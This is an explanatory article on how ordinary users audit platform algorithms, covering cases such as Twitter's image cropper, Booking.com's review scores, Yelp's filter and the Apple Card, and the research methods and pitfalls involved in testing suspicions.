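Twitter responded in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), dated October 1, that it had tested the cropper before launch but should have published its method at the same time so that outsiders could check it. Its analyses so far had not shown racial or gender bias, but it acknowledged that automatic cropping could cause harm. It planned to rely less on machine learning and to let people preview how their pictures would appear before posting them.

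Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a much larger test, which they reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They took photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records gender and ethnicity, and sorted them into four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they drew one photograph at random from each, joined the two side by side, and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pair of groups.

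Twitter published the main results as differences from parity (an even split). The table shows them instead as the share of pairs in which the model favoured each group, and includes the paper's comparison of white women with Black men.

| Groups compared | Group the model favoured | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
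| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

These results partly support the users' suspicions. The model favoured white faces over Black ones, which Twitter's earlier analyses had not shown. Some users had also complained that it chose men over women, but on average it favoured women.

The smallest preference in the table, 52%, was for white men over Black men, the comparison that Arcieri's post had made famous. A preference that small cannot explain why McConnell still appeared when the two men changed places. Something particular to those photographs must have mattered much more than the average difference between the groups. Arcieri was right about which group was favored, but anyone who took his example as typical would have greatly overestimated the disparity.

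The margin of error was about one percentage point, so even the 52% result was unlikely to be chance. However, that margin applies only to this collection of photographs. The collection included only 213 white women, so each appeared about 47 times in a run of 10,000 pairs. Repeated draws measure the model's preference within the collection precisely, but can't show whether it would be the same for the holiday photographs that ordinary users post.

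A small difference in scores could also remove the lower-scoring person from the preview entirely, because the cropper used only the highest-scoring point. Everyone who uploaded the same picture saw the same person cut out. Yee and colleagues warn that relying on the top score alone can amplify a small disparity as popular images spread.

### Skin colour or contrast?

The researchers also looked for the cause of the disparity. Resizing all the photographs to the same height barely changed the results. They then scored each photograph on its own, rather than joined to another, and compared the highest scores. Women still scored higher than men. But among men, Black faces now scored higher than white faces, and among women, the gap in favour of white faces narrowed.

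Since the photographs were the same, the model must have been responding partly to the whole joined image. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out more. Prabhu's portraits had plain white backgrounds, which make dark skin stand out more, and his results leaned towards Black faces. Both tests' results may therefore be accurate for the pictures they used.

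This is confounding, in which the feature being tested varies together with another that could produce the same result. Collecting more photographs doesn't remove it. If all 1,000 people in the example above had used pictures with dark backgrounds, their 10,000 results would have measured the combined effect of skin colour and background very precisely. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to photograph the same people against different backgrounds.

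Yee and colleagues consider contrast a possible but unproven explanation. They also suggest that the contrast between dark eyes and light skin could raise scores, and that make-up might help explain why women's photographs scored higher. In their view, none of these explanations would excuse the disparity. A person is still cropped out of the preview if the software reacted to the wall behind her rather than to her skin. But the cause matters to anyone trying to fix the cropper, and to a user who claims that Twitter intended the result.

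### The same cropper and a different suspicion

Users had also complained that the cropper focused on women's bodies. In January 2019 one of them noticed a preview for an article in VentureBeat, a technology publication. The article's picture showed two women and two men, and the crop had cut off both women's heads but neither of the men's.

Yee and colleagues tested whether the cropping model had learned to focus on women's bodies, using 100 photographs of women and 100 of men. The photographs were all tall enough that they were likely to show more than a face. In each group, the crop missed the head in no more than three pictures, usually landing instead on something like a badge or the number on a sports shirt. They found no sign of a focus on women's bodies, although they called the analysis preliminary.

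Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane reached a different conclusion in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, which examined croppers from Twitter, Google and Apple. They found that crops focused on women's bodies were worryingly common in full-length photographs of a single woman in front of a backdrop covered with logos. The two studies are compatible if text and logos attract the crop, because a logo beside a woman's waist could then produce an offensive preview even if the model doesn't favour women's bodies.

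The disagreement shows how much a test's result depends on which inputs the tester chooses. A user who tries a dozen portraits would probably find nothing, while one who photographs people at sponsored events might see the problem repeatedly. Random sampling keeps testers from picking only the striking cases, but it can miss a fault that occurs mainly in an uncommon kind of picture.

In March 2021 Twitter began testing a feature that showed standard-sized photographs in full, and later released it to everyone. The company concluded that people, rather than an algorithm, should decide how to crop an image. Users could no longer repeat the original tests on such photographs in the timeline, but Twitter published its code so that others could check the analysis.

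### Varying an input until it reaches a limit

Guests on the travel site Booking.com found a simpler fault. The site used to ask them to rate a hotel's location, cleanliness, comfort, value, facilities and staff. For each, the guest picked one of four faces, from sad to happy, and the site averaged the six marks into a score out of ten. Some unhappy guests chose the saddest face every time, expecting a score of 0 or 1, but got 2.5.

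According to Shen and colleagues, guests then tried different combinations to see whether the score would ever go lower. This method works well when a system uses a fixed rule to turn a few inputs into a number. The same six faces always give the same score, so a guest who enters the lowest possible marks and gets 2.5 has found the bottom of the scale, and anyone else can confirm it in a minute.

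A notice from Booking.com to hotels, copied in *Major changes to review scoring method on Booking com*, confirms that the saddest face was worth 2.5. The other three were worth 5, 7.5 and 10. If Booking.com had spread the four scores evenly from 0 to 10, they would have been 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10. The site's rule therefore raised the lowest scores most and left the highest unchanged. A traveller who assumed the scale began at zero would think a bad hotel was mediocre, but would judge an excellent one correctly.

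Guests disagreed about the reason. Some thought Booking.com was deliberately inflating poor hotels' scores, others that its scores were too high in general, and others that the calculation was wrong. Their tests could not show which explanation was right, because a score of 2.5 was consistent with all three. The company earned money from bookings, so it had a possible motive, but a designer who just found four equal steps convenient would have produced the same arithmetic.

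*Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2017) audited the rule's effect by comparing the ratings of 803 hotels on three sites. One site's ratings were up to 37% higher than those elsewhere, and the gap was largest for hotels of low to medium quality, as the rule's arithmetic would predict. Different sites may attract different guests, which could account for some of the gap. The researchers also studied reviews by 162 users who had each discovered the problem independently and used their reviews to warn other travellers about the rating system.

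Researchers who used Booking.com's reviews as data had missed the same fault. Mellinas, Martínez María-Dolores and Bernal García (2015) pointed out in *Booking.com* that these researchers had assumed a scale from 0 or 1 to 10. A guest filling in the form could notice the fault more easily than someone downloading thousands of finished scores, because she knew what score she had meant to give.

Booking.com eventually asked guests to choose an overall score from 1 to 10 themselves. Shen and colleagues think this was probably an indirect result of the users' audit. Booking.com's notice of the change also credited feedback, but it was addressed to hotels, so owners' complaints may have influenced the decision more than guests' reviews did.

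The method is much less reliable for systems with many hidden inputs. A creator could post more and more often to find out when her reach stops growing, but her audience, her topics and the competition would change along the way.

### Looking from another account

A user who suspects that a site is suppressing her content needs to see what other people see. Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, uses software to move reviews that it judges to be fake or unreliable to a separate page of "not recommended" reviews, and leaves them out of the business's rating. *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2019) explains that a user whose review has been filtered still sees it among the recommended ones while she is logged in. She can discover the filtering only by logging out or using another account.

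Comparing where a Yelp review appears when its writer is logged in and logged out is a strong test because she can see both views at almost the same moment. If the review moves when she logs out, Yelp is showing her something different from what it shows the public. Researchers used this comparison in interviews with 15 Yelp users, nine of whom had at least one filtered review. They asked each participant to find one of their own reviews while logged in and to say whether other people would see it in the same place. If a participant with a filtered review said yes, the researchers showed them where other people would see it.

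Users can't tell from the result why Yelp filtered the review. The software may have flagged the reviewer's profile as suspicious, or it may have made a mistake. An unfiltered review also doesn't prove that the filter treats everyone equally.

Checking from another account gives weaker evidence when the feed is personalised. A new account has no history, so its feed will differ from an established one even if the platform suppresses nobody. If a user's post is missing from a friend's feed, the software may have hidden it from everyone or only ranked it low for that friend. Checking from several unrelated accounts helps, especially if searching for the post's exact words from those accounts doesn't find it either.

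### Before and after

Business owners accused Yelp of extortion, which the company denied, and cited timing as evidence. Many said that the filter removed their positive reviews after they turned down a sales call about advertising. Some also reported that filtered negative reviews had reappeared. Owners began checking what happened to their reviews after sales calls from Yelp, and reviewers visited businesses and posted new reviews to see whether they would stay visible.

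A before-and-after comparison can show that something changed but not why, because other things can change over the same period. Suppose the filter removes a positive review from one business in 20 each week, for reasons unrelated to advertising. If 1,000 businesses turn down a sales call, about 50 will lose a positive review within a week anyway. Those 50 owners will find the timing suspicious, while the other 950 will have no reason to mention the call on a forum.

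To test the accusation properly, the owners would have needed to compare how often reviews disappeared from businesses that declined the offer with how often they disappeared from businesses that accepted it or never received a call. If the rate was much higher among those that declined, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The owners would also have needed to consider another theory from the forums, that the filter removed reviews by people with no profile picture, few friends or a habit of writing very short comments. Small businesses with many first-time reviewers could lose reviews for that reason, whether or not they accepted the offer.

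The system may also change between the two observations. Mellinas, Di Nolfo-Aiassa and Martin-Fuentes (2025), in *The weight of a review*, studied an update Booking.com made in January 2025. A hotel's score had been the plain average of its reviews over three years. The update gave 85% of the weight to reviews from the latest 12 months, 10% to those from the year before and 5% to those from the oldest year. The researchers worked out these weights from 74,882 reviews of 100 Spanish hotels.

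A hotel that averaged 7 in each of the two earlier years and 9 in the latest, with the same number of reviews every year, would have scored about 7.7 under the old rule and 8.7 under the new one. An owner who had bought advertising that month might easily have credited the advertising, and a rival whose service had slipped might have suspected a penalty. Both would have noticed a real change in their scores but missed that the new rule caused it.

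Pooled tests are also less reliable when the system changes during testing. If half of 10,000 results come from before an update and half from after it, the combined result may not describe either version accurately. Users can reduce this problem by recording dates and by alternating between two conditions instead of testing one for a week and then the other.

### Comparing results with other people

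Two people can test a system by comparing what it gives them. Shen and colleagues describe how the technology entrepreneur Hansson noticed that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Their shared finances made this a better comparison than one between strangers because they ruled out some obvious explanations other than gender.

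But two people never differ in only one respect, and the card's issuer could have used debts, past accounts or other records that differed between the couple. Comparing many couples would help, but only if couples with equal credit limits were as likely to report them as couples with very different ones. Otherwise, large gaps would be overrepresented, which is the same flaw as in the posts with ten white faces out of ten.

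The comparison is even harder for feeds. If a man and a woman see different job advertisements, the software may have used their gender, but it may also have used their location, their age or what they searched for last week. A swap test would require two accounts with the same history that differ only in stated gender, as in a sock puppet audit.

### What people report when researchers ask them to look

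Most of what is known about users' tests comes from famous cases. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, instead watched 23 people look for harmful behaviour in algorithms. The participants were aged 20 to 64, and the researchers made a particular effort to include people from marginalised groups.

In the first part, each participant spent about an hour searching Google Images while thinking aloud. The researchers set five tasks whose results they expected to be biased, such as finding a picture of a librarian, a wedding or a "thug". Participants usually spotted the expected bias and often others. For example, the researchers had chosen the wedding search for its Western, Christian results, but many participants also pointed out that the results included no disabled people. Participants then tried their own searches.

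Participants next kept a diary for 14 days, recording possible cases of harmful bias with a screenshot and an explanation. Twenty-two of them sent in 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from active searching. The researchers paid $5 for each report, up to $30, which gave participants a reason to search.

Only 84 of the 160 reports gave evidence, or even a suggestion, that an algorithm was responsible, while 126 explained in writing why the behaviour was harmful. Seventy-seven did both. Participants described harm more often than they connected it to an algorithm. The figures don't measure accuracy, because the researchers had encouraged people to report cases they were unsure about. A developer who received the 76 reports that didn't point to an algorithm would first have to find out whether the software was involved.

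DeVos and colleagues describe the process in three stages, which people can repeat or take in a different order:

- Search inspiration: something gives the user an idea of where to look. One participant typed "nagging" and saw Google suggest "wife", while another searched for maids after remembering the film *The Help*.
- Sensemaking: the user interprets the results, often by comparing them with her expectations or with another search. One participant looked up "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood" to see how the pictures differed.
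- Remediation: the user tries to avoid or correct the problem, for instance by rewording the search, warning friends or putting pressure on the company.

The user's knowledge and beliefs affect every stage, as does the platform's design. Google Images displays results in a grid, which makes it easy to notice that nearly everyone in them is white. The researchers warn that such patterns may be harder to see on other systems, so participants might have found less if the study had started with a feed that shows one video at a time.

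Fourteen participants used comparisons to make sense of what they saw, but they had no agreed standard for judging them. Some thought the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while others thought they lacked diversity. Finding one or two people from a minority group persuaded some participants that the results were inclusive and others that they were badly unbalanced.

Thirteen participants judged the search results by whether they matched reality as they understood it. Some also did the reverse and used the results to infer what reality was like. One saw mostly women in a search and concluded that the field must be mainly female. Someone who reasons this way cannot detect bias in the results, because she is using them as her standard for what is accurate.

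Participants' expectations also influenced their verdicts. Some ran a search because they expected a particular bias, then decided on little or no evidence that they had been right. DeVos and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But one participant, who searched for "cooks" and "cooking" expecting to see mostly women at home, concluded that the results did not fit the stereotype.

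Finally, the researchers held four workshops in which groups of three to five participants examined reports from the diaries. The groups often noticed what a report had left out. One group, discussing a complaint that YouTube kept recommending game-design videos aimed at men, wanted to know the user's gender, age and previous searches, and whether personalised advertising was on. Another group discussed a search for pierced ears that had returned only white women. One participant had thought the screenshot was a jewellery company's advertisement, in which case Google's ranking might have had nothing to do with the result.

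## How do users investigate together, and why do some cases spread?

The workshop researchers brought people together and gave them reports to discuss. On a real platform, users who suspect the same fault have to find one another and then, with nobody in charge, work out what to test.

### Four phases of an everyday audit

Shen and colleagues divide an everyday audit into four phases:

- Initiation: one or more users come across a fault, usually by accident while using the system normally.
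- Raising awareness: they tell other people, who may pass the news on or join in.
- Hypothesising and testing: users propose explanations and run tests to support or rule them out.
- Remediation: something changes. The company may alter the system, journalists may cover the problem, or users may sue.

Real audits can skip phases, repeat them or stop early. They also start in different ways. Madland noticed the Twitter crop on his own, while business owners in different cities began to suspect Yelp's filter around the same time.

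People also divide the work. In 2019 a group of YouTubers set out to show that YouTube was removing advertising income from LGBTQ+ videos. Some collected keywords, tried new examples and checked one another's findings. A larger group of supporters publicised the issue and criticised the company on Twitter.

A company's fix can be incomplete. In 2020 Google announced that it had stopped its translation software from assigning stereotyped genders to professions when translating from gender-neutral languages, but in 2021 users found the same problem in other languages. Users sometimes try to fix a problem themselves, which Shen and colleagues call collective repair. For example, TikTok users who believed that the platform was suppressing LGBTQ+ creators and creators of colour commented on those creators' videos to help them spread.

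Shen and colleagues built this account from cases that had already attracted attention. They took keywords from well-known examples and searched news and social media for more, which gave them 15 cases. They then studied four closely, partly because there was plenty of material on each. Two were complaints about Twitter's cropping, one about race and one about gender, and the other two were about the Yelp filter and the Booking.com scores.

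Such a search misses users who notice a fault, tell a few friends and give up. The 15 cases therefore show that audits can pass through these phases, but not how often they get past the first one or how many of the original suspicions are correct. The search was also less likely to find complaints about steering or flattery, because its terms included "bias" and "harm" but not "manipulation".

### Two complaints about one cropper

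The gender complaint about Twitter's cropper is a useful comparison because it attracted little attention. When a user pointed out the crop of VentureBeat's picture in January 2019, only a handful of people joined in, and they mostly discussed whether Twitter or VentureBeat was to blame. Someone raised the issue again in September 2020, just after the racial complaint had spread. More than a thousand people liked the tweet, but few discussed it or ran tests.

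Shen and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the difference. The people who started the two complaints had similarly large followings, so the size of the original audience probably doesn't explain it. The Black Lives Matter movement may have made users more alert to racial bias in 2020. Users may also have cared less about gender bias, but a separate November 2020 thread testing the cropper for gender bias drew almost four times as much engagement as the earlier gender complaints.

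They also suggest that the racial complaint spread like a meme, which people copy and vary. Anyone could put two faces at opposite ends of a long picture and post the result. This explanation fits the details well. The two-face test always cuts somebody out, so even a fair cropper would give users a striking picture to post about half the time. When Twitter's researchers later tested photographs of women, the crop rarely missed the head, so users who tried to reproduce the VentureBeat crop would usually have had nothing to show. But the two complaints began 20 months apart and differed in many other ways, and Shen and colleagues leave the question open.

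If ease of copying matters, how far a complaint spreads is a poor guide to how serious the fault is. Some faults are hard to show in a single picture, and others appear only in unusual circumstances.

### A place to compare notes

On Yelp's discussion forums, business owners and reviewers argued over explanations and reported the results of their tests. Booking.com guests had no such forum and could mention the 2.5 minimum only in their hotel reviews, so each guest tested the scoring system more or less alone.

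Although nobody had proved the bias, the Yelp complaint attracted wide publicity and led to nearly 700 lawsuits, all unsuccessful. The Booking.com complaint was easy to prove but got little publicity. Shen and colleagues suggest that discussion draws more people in and keeps them involved. They also note that Yelp's filter threatened business owners' livelihoods, while Booking.com guests mainly could no longer trust a score. The comparison can't separate these explanations because Yelp users had both a discussion forum and higher stakes.

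A forum also has drawbacks. The company under suspicion can suppress the discussion if it runs the forum. Long threads are hard to keep organised, and in all four cases users had no good way to track what others had already tested. Newcomers could easily repeat old work or miss a result that contradicted their theory.

### What people contribute

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) measured who did what in four cases on Twitter: the cropper, the Apple Card complaint, ImageNet Roulette and Portrait AI. ImageNet Roulette was an art project that labelled people in uploaded photographs, often offensively. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen built it to expose biases in ImageNet, a collection of images used to train AI systems. Portrait AI is an app that redraws photographs as old European paintings, and it often made people of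 colour look white.

The researchers found tweets by keyword and used software to remove irrelevant ones, which left 17,984. In three of the cases, a burst of tweets was followed by occasional ones over a long period. The cropping case produced 11,323 tweets, 3,378 of them posted three days after Madland's first. Portrait AI was the exception, with sporadic complaints over 20 months and never more than 102 tweets in a day.

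Depending on the case, between 86% and 94% of participants posted only once. Outside the cropping case, the average conversation contained fewer than 1.3 relevant tweets, so people were mostly posting separately rather than talking to one another. The cropping case averaged about 13, but only because a few enormous threads raised the average.

Li and colleagues sorted 1,800 tweets by hand into five roles, then trained software to classify the rest, which it did with 88% accuracy. Each tweet had at most one role, and some had none. The table shows each role's share of the tweets in each case.

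| Role | What the tweet does | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising | Suggests a cause or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence collection | Gives a result or a personal experience | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification | Shares news or information, or tags other people | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Contextualisation | Relates the case to wider social or technical issues | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
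| Escalation | Reacts emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The people who posted most were rarely those whose tweets spread furthest. In three of the cases, only one account was in both the top ten for number of tweets and the top ten for likes and retweets. Celebrities helped most in the Apple Card case, where the ten accounts with the most engagement had a median of about 123,000 followers. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak was among those who reported a similar experience.

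The cases also differed in how easily users could compare results. Many people tested the cropper with the same photographs of Obama and McConnell. Users of ImageNet Roulette and Portrait AI mostly uploaded their own faces, and anyone who wanted to test the Apple Card had to apply for credit. Comparing results is even harder when a system adapts to each person. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how someone interacts with a personalised AI tool.

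### Does attention matter more than evidence?

Li and colleagues conclude that amplification and escalation seem especially important for getting a response. They think even a single angry tweet can help, because thousands of such tweets make a topic trend and attract journalists.

The outcomes partly support this. Three of the cases attracted heavy press coverage, and all three led to action. Twitter changed its cropping, ImageNet removed about 600,000 images, and New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card. Portrait AI received little coverage. Its makers apologized in the app description and promised a fix, but had not delivered one by the time of the study.

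The amount of evidence doesn't explain this difference. Multiplying the shares in the table by the number of tweets in each case gives about 1,100 evidence tweets for cropping and about 1,040 for Portrait AI. However, the Portrait AI figure overstates how much auditing there was, because many people shared their portraits without meaning to question the app.

Timing is a bigger problem for the conclusion. On November 9, 2019, two days after the first complaint, the regulator said it would investigate the Apple Card. Tweets about the card peaked on November 11, so many of the amplifying tweets came after the response they are supposed to have helped bring about. Some shared news from as late as 2021. Similarly, in the cropping case, people shared a newspaper article about Twitter's apology. A response gives people news to share, so a case may have a high proportion of amplifying tweets partly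 because it succeeded.

Outrage doesn't seem to be necessary for getting a response either. Emotional reactions made up 69% of the cropping tweets and almost none of the Apple Card tweets, yet both cases got one. The classification may also not separate evidence from outrage reliably, because Li and colleagues examined only the text of tweets. The software could have counted a test picture with an angry caption as escalation.

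They acknowledge that their figures are descriptive and can't identify causes, and that they chose highly visible cases. A better test would compare complaints with similar evidence but different amounts of publicity. For now, it is reasonable to think that publicity makes a response more likely, whether or not the complaint is correct. In the Apple Card case, for example, the regulator later found no unlawful discrimination.

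### Fans who test for years

Fan clubs show what a longer and better-organised investigation can look like. In *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs between 2021 and 2023, and also interviewed 15 ordinary members. The clubs want to make their favourite pop idols more visible, which attracts sponsors and television invitations. Like everyday auditors, they have to work out how ranking systems behave, though they are not trying to expose harm.

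Organisers usually start with instructions that other clubs have published. They combine the most promising ideas, ask members to try them, and check whether the members' comments rise above those of rival fans. Then they revise the instructions and try again.

One organiser learned from a fan who worked at the company behind Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, that interacting with the top posts on a topic would help it trend. She wrote new instructions, her members followed them, and the topic trended for about two hours, which she took as confirmation. But her members were already promoting the topic heavily, so it might have trended whichever posts they chose. She could have tested the tip by asking them to put the same effort into top posts for some topics and ordinary posts for others, and repeating the comparison several times.

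Club organisers believe that long reply chains raise a comment's position on Weibo only if the people replying have paid membership and "die-hard fan" status, which requires interacting with an account on at least five of the previous 30 days. Otherwise, they think, Weibo may treat the replies as bot activity and push them down. Clubs with huge followings therefore tell everyone to avoid the tactic, while smaller clubs for Korean pop idols let only qualifying members use it.

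Other theories remain unsettled. According to one rumour, a video needed 100,000 plays within 24 hours, along with enough likes and comments, to reach the trending list on the video site Bilibili. But fans saw some videos reach the list with fewer plays and others miss it with more. They concluded that they did not know the rule and kept experimenting.

The platforms' reactions are some outside evidence that the tactics work. In December 2020 Weibo moved entertainment topics to a separate trending list after fans had repeatedly manipulated the main one. In 2023 the South Korean streaming service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to raise idols' rankings. These changes don't confirm the fans' explanations of how the systems worked. Each change can also make the fans' old instructions useless.

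The clubs keep going partly because they are hierarchical. Organisers decide what to do and pass on simplified instructions, so ordinary members have little chance to spot a mistaken theory. Organisers use what fans call "guilt-tripping", telling members that an idol has nobody else to rely on. Clubs may also give active members priority for concert tickets. Even so, the organisers estimate that only about 10% of a club's followers join in daily tasks and 3% to 5% in complicated ones. Two of the researchers worked alongside the organisers, who sometimes adopted their suggestions, so the study may have influenced the testing it describes.

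### Shared theories and pooled numbers

Less organised groups often act on a shared theory without testing it. *Boosting popularity* (2025) describes Chinese internet users working together to make comments more visible, guided by folk theories of ranking. *TikTok, Do Your Thing* (2025) examines comments on TikTok videos whose creators were trying to find a particular person. The researchers classed 175 comments as attempts to help the videos spread. Some commenters mentioned their location, hoping that TikTok would show the video to people nearby. If the creator finds the person, the comments may seem to have worked, but TikTok might have spread the video anyway.

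Talking about algorithms may therefore do little to help people understand them. Schellewald (2022) argues this in *Theorizing “Stories About Algorithms” as a Mechanism in the Formation and Maintenance*, a study of young adults who used TikTok. Bishop was more optimistic about gossip among beauty vloggers, perhaps because vloggers can compare view counts, while viewers mostly have anecdotes.

Shared beliefs can also reflect a community's wider distrust. Li (2026), in *Conspiracies and Algorithms*, studies how Reddit's conspiracy community perceives and criticises algorithms, and argues for treating such views as social as well as individual. A group that already expects manipulation may easily agree on an explanation and have little reason to look for evidence against it.

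Political events can quickly turn scattered problems into a shared suspicion. In January 2026, after an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis, TikTok users reported that they could not upload videos critical of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. *Social media as state media* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026) describes a video by the law professor Stephen Vladeck that was still "under review" after nine hours. Vladeck reported the delay on Bluesky, a different social network, where TikTok could not hide his complaint. As with Yelp's filter, showing that TikTok was singling out critics would require comparing how often it delayed their videos with how often it delayed videos on other subjects.

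Even large amounts of shared data can mislead. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested claims that TikTok hides one side of political disputes. Every hour for most of April 2026, they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts, collecting 556,946 observations. The accounts took opposing sides on immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine.

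When the researchers treated every hourly view count as separate evidence, they found a gap in reach between the two sides. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance appeared to be less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. But the counts were not separate evidence, because a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next and videos from one account share an audience. When the researchers reduced each account to a single value, the gap disappeared. The side that had seemed suppressed also had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic. These differences could affect its reach without any suppression.

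Creators who pool screenshots of their view counts could make the same mistake. The study's results suggest that moderate or large suppression of either side was unlikely among the accounts it followed, but they don't rule out small effects or the demotion of individual posts.

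## How often are users' suspicions correct?

No study has measured how often users' suspicions are correct overall. Researchers would need a representative sample of suspicions and a way to check each one, and they have neither. The known cases, including the four that Li and colleagues studied, are mostly ones that attracted attention.

Companies usually hold the records that could show whether a user's suspicion is correct. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, describes a confidential TikTok document that Bloomberg reported on that August. TikTok had changed its algorithm to stop people from repeatedly seeing harmful subjects, but it withheld the changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. Someone in that group might have noticed that her feed kept returning to distressing videos, but she could not have known that most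 other users had a protection she lacked.

### Event, cause and motive

A suspicion often combines three claims, and a user can be right about one and wrong about another:

- Event: something happened, such as a video getting almost no views.
- Cause: a particular thing produced it, such as a hidden penalty on the video's subject.
- Motive: the company had a particular reason for wanting it, such as pleasing a politician.

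A single accuracy rate for users' suspicions would mean little, because users can be right about what happened but wrong about the cause or the motive. Suppose 100 creators each accuse a platform of hiding a video for political reasons. If 90 of the videos lost views, a hidden penalty caused 20 of those losses, and the company had political reasons for five of the penalties, then 90% of the creators were right about the event, 20% about the cause and 5% about the motive. In a real case, people who accused Twitter's cropper of favouring white faces were right about the average result, but their tests could not show why it happened or whether anyone intended it.

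### Predicting what an algorithm will do

Popowski and colleagues built their own algorithms to avoid the problem of secret ones. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States and gave each one a feed of political posts from X, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants studied the feed for at least a minute without any explanation of how it worked. They then saw ten pairs of posts, predicted which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. After that, they made 30 more predictions without feedback. Random guessing would get about half of them right.

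The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm well only if it met three conditions:

- Available: the idea behind the ranking comes easily to mind. The number of likes does, but the proportion of commas in a post's punctuation doesn't.
- Compact: people can grasp the ranking as a single idea. Writing quality is compact, but a ranking that rewards good or bad writing depending on how many likes the post has isn't.
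- Aligned: the algorithm applies the idea as a person would. A ranking by likes stops being aligned if the researchers randomly swap some of the posts' positions.

Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it did not. Average accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm that met all three and at most 61.6% for every other algorithm. The researchers found no evidence that meeting only one or two of the conditions improved accuracy.

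The technical complexity of a ranking mattered much less to whether people could predict it. People could predict a ranking based on a deep learning model's scores for severe toxicity, because they recognise extreme abuse when they read it. They did little better than chance when the ranking used a simple count of first-person pronouns, because few people think to look for those.

The researchers asked participants how they thought the algorithm worked. Only 133 of the 1,250 described it correctly or nearly so, and 125 of these had been using one of the five algorithms that met all three conditions. People whose descriptions matched the algorithm completely got 97.5% of their predictions right, while those whose descriptions were completely wrong averaged 55%.

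However, some participants predicted the rankings well even though their theories were wrong. In this set of posts, ranking by replies put every pair in the same order as ranking by likes, so a participant who thought the algorithm used replies rather than likes could get a perfect score without discovering her mistake. Another participant put the shorter post first and got 87% right, although the algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Similarly, a creator may believe that a platform penalises videos about a certain topic. If those videos also attract few likes, she may correctly predict which ones will fail but be wrong about the cause.

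People who guessed wrong usually named a familiar factor. Of those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought it used likes, views or similar counts. Smaller shares wrongly believed that their algorithm used posting time (19%) or partisan leaning (17%). All the posts were about politics, which may have made people more likely to suspect partisanship than they would be in an ordinary feed.

Participants also rated their confidence at several points. In their written answers, people with wrong theories often admitted they were unsure, and 85 participants said they had no idea how the algorithm worked. But the researchers found some undue confidence in theories that covered only part of an algorithm's behaviour. More than 50 participants described adding factors after the practice questions contradicted a simpler theory. One eventually listed views, retweets, the date and whether the post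 mentioned Trump or Biden, without saying how these combined. Such a list is hard to disprove because some combination of the factors will fit almost any result.

The 85% and 54% figures don't measure how often users' real suspicions are correct. Each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, which made the differences unusually clear. The algorithms did not change or adapt to the user, and few resembled those that platforms use. Popowski and colleagues expect many real feeds to be harder to predict because they combine too many unrelated signals. But people use real feeds for months and can learn from one another, while these participants had about 20 minutes.

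In an earlier version of the experiment, people predicted a ranking based on the ratio of likes to views more accurately than the theory implied they would. The researchers traced this to other features of the posts that happened to give the same answers, and a follow-up showed that accuracy fell when they removed the overlap. They then dropped that algorithm and two others from the final study, but roughly doubled the total number of algorithms.

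### The Apple Card

The entrepreneur Hansson blamed sex discrimination for his Apple Card credit limit being 20 times his wife's. His complaint went further than most because a regulator could demand records from Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and set both limits.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) covers two kinds of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment is the deliberate use of a forbidden characteristic, such as sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral produces unequal results. Investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York. They used regression, a statistical method that can compare men's and women's results while accounting for other differences between them.

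The New York State Department of Financial Services found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes when they applied for the Apple Card, and found no evidence of intentional or unintentional discrimination. The trade publication Banking Dive summarised this as a finding that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, had not discriminated intentionally, but the department had also looked for unintended disparities.

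The investigators also asked the bank to explain its decision in each complaint. In every case the bank cited factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. Many of the couples thought sharing their finances entitled them to equal credit limits, but spouses with joint bank accounts typically had different credit scores. Sometimes only one of them was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had just one.

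Hansson was right that his wife's credit limit was lower than his, but the regulator's analysis did not support his explanation. He was also right that the process was opaque. A customer service agent could not tell him why the limits differed, and the law required lenders to explain refusals but not low limits. Within days of the complaints, the bank raised the limits of his wife and the wife of Apple's co-founder to match their husbands'. The original limits may have been mistakes, or the bank may have wanted to stop the bad publicity.

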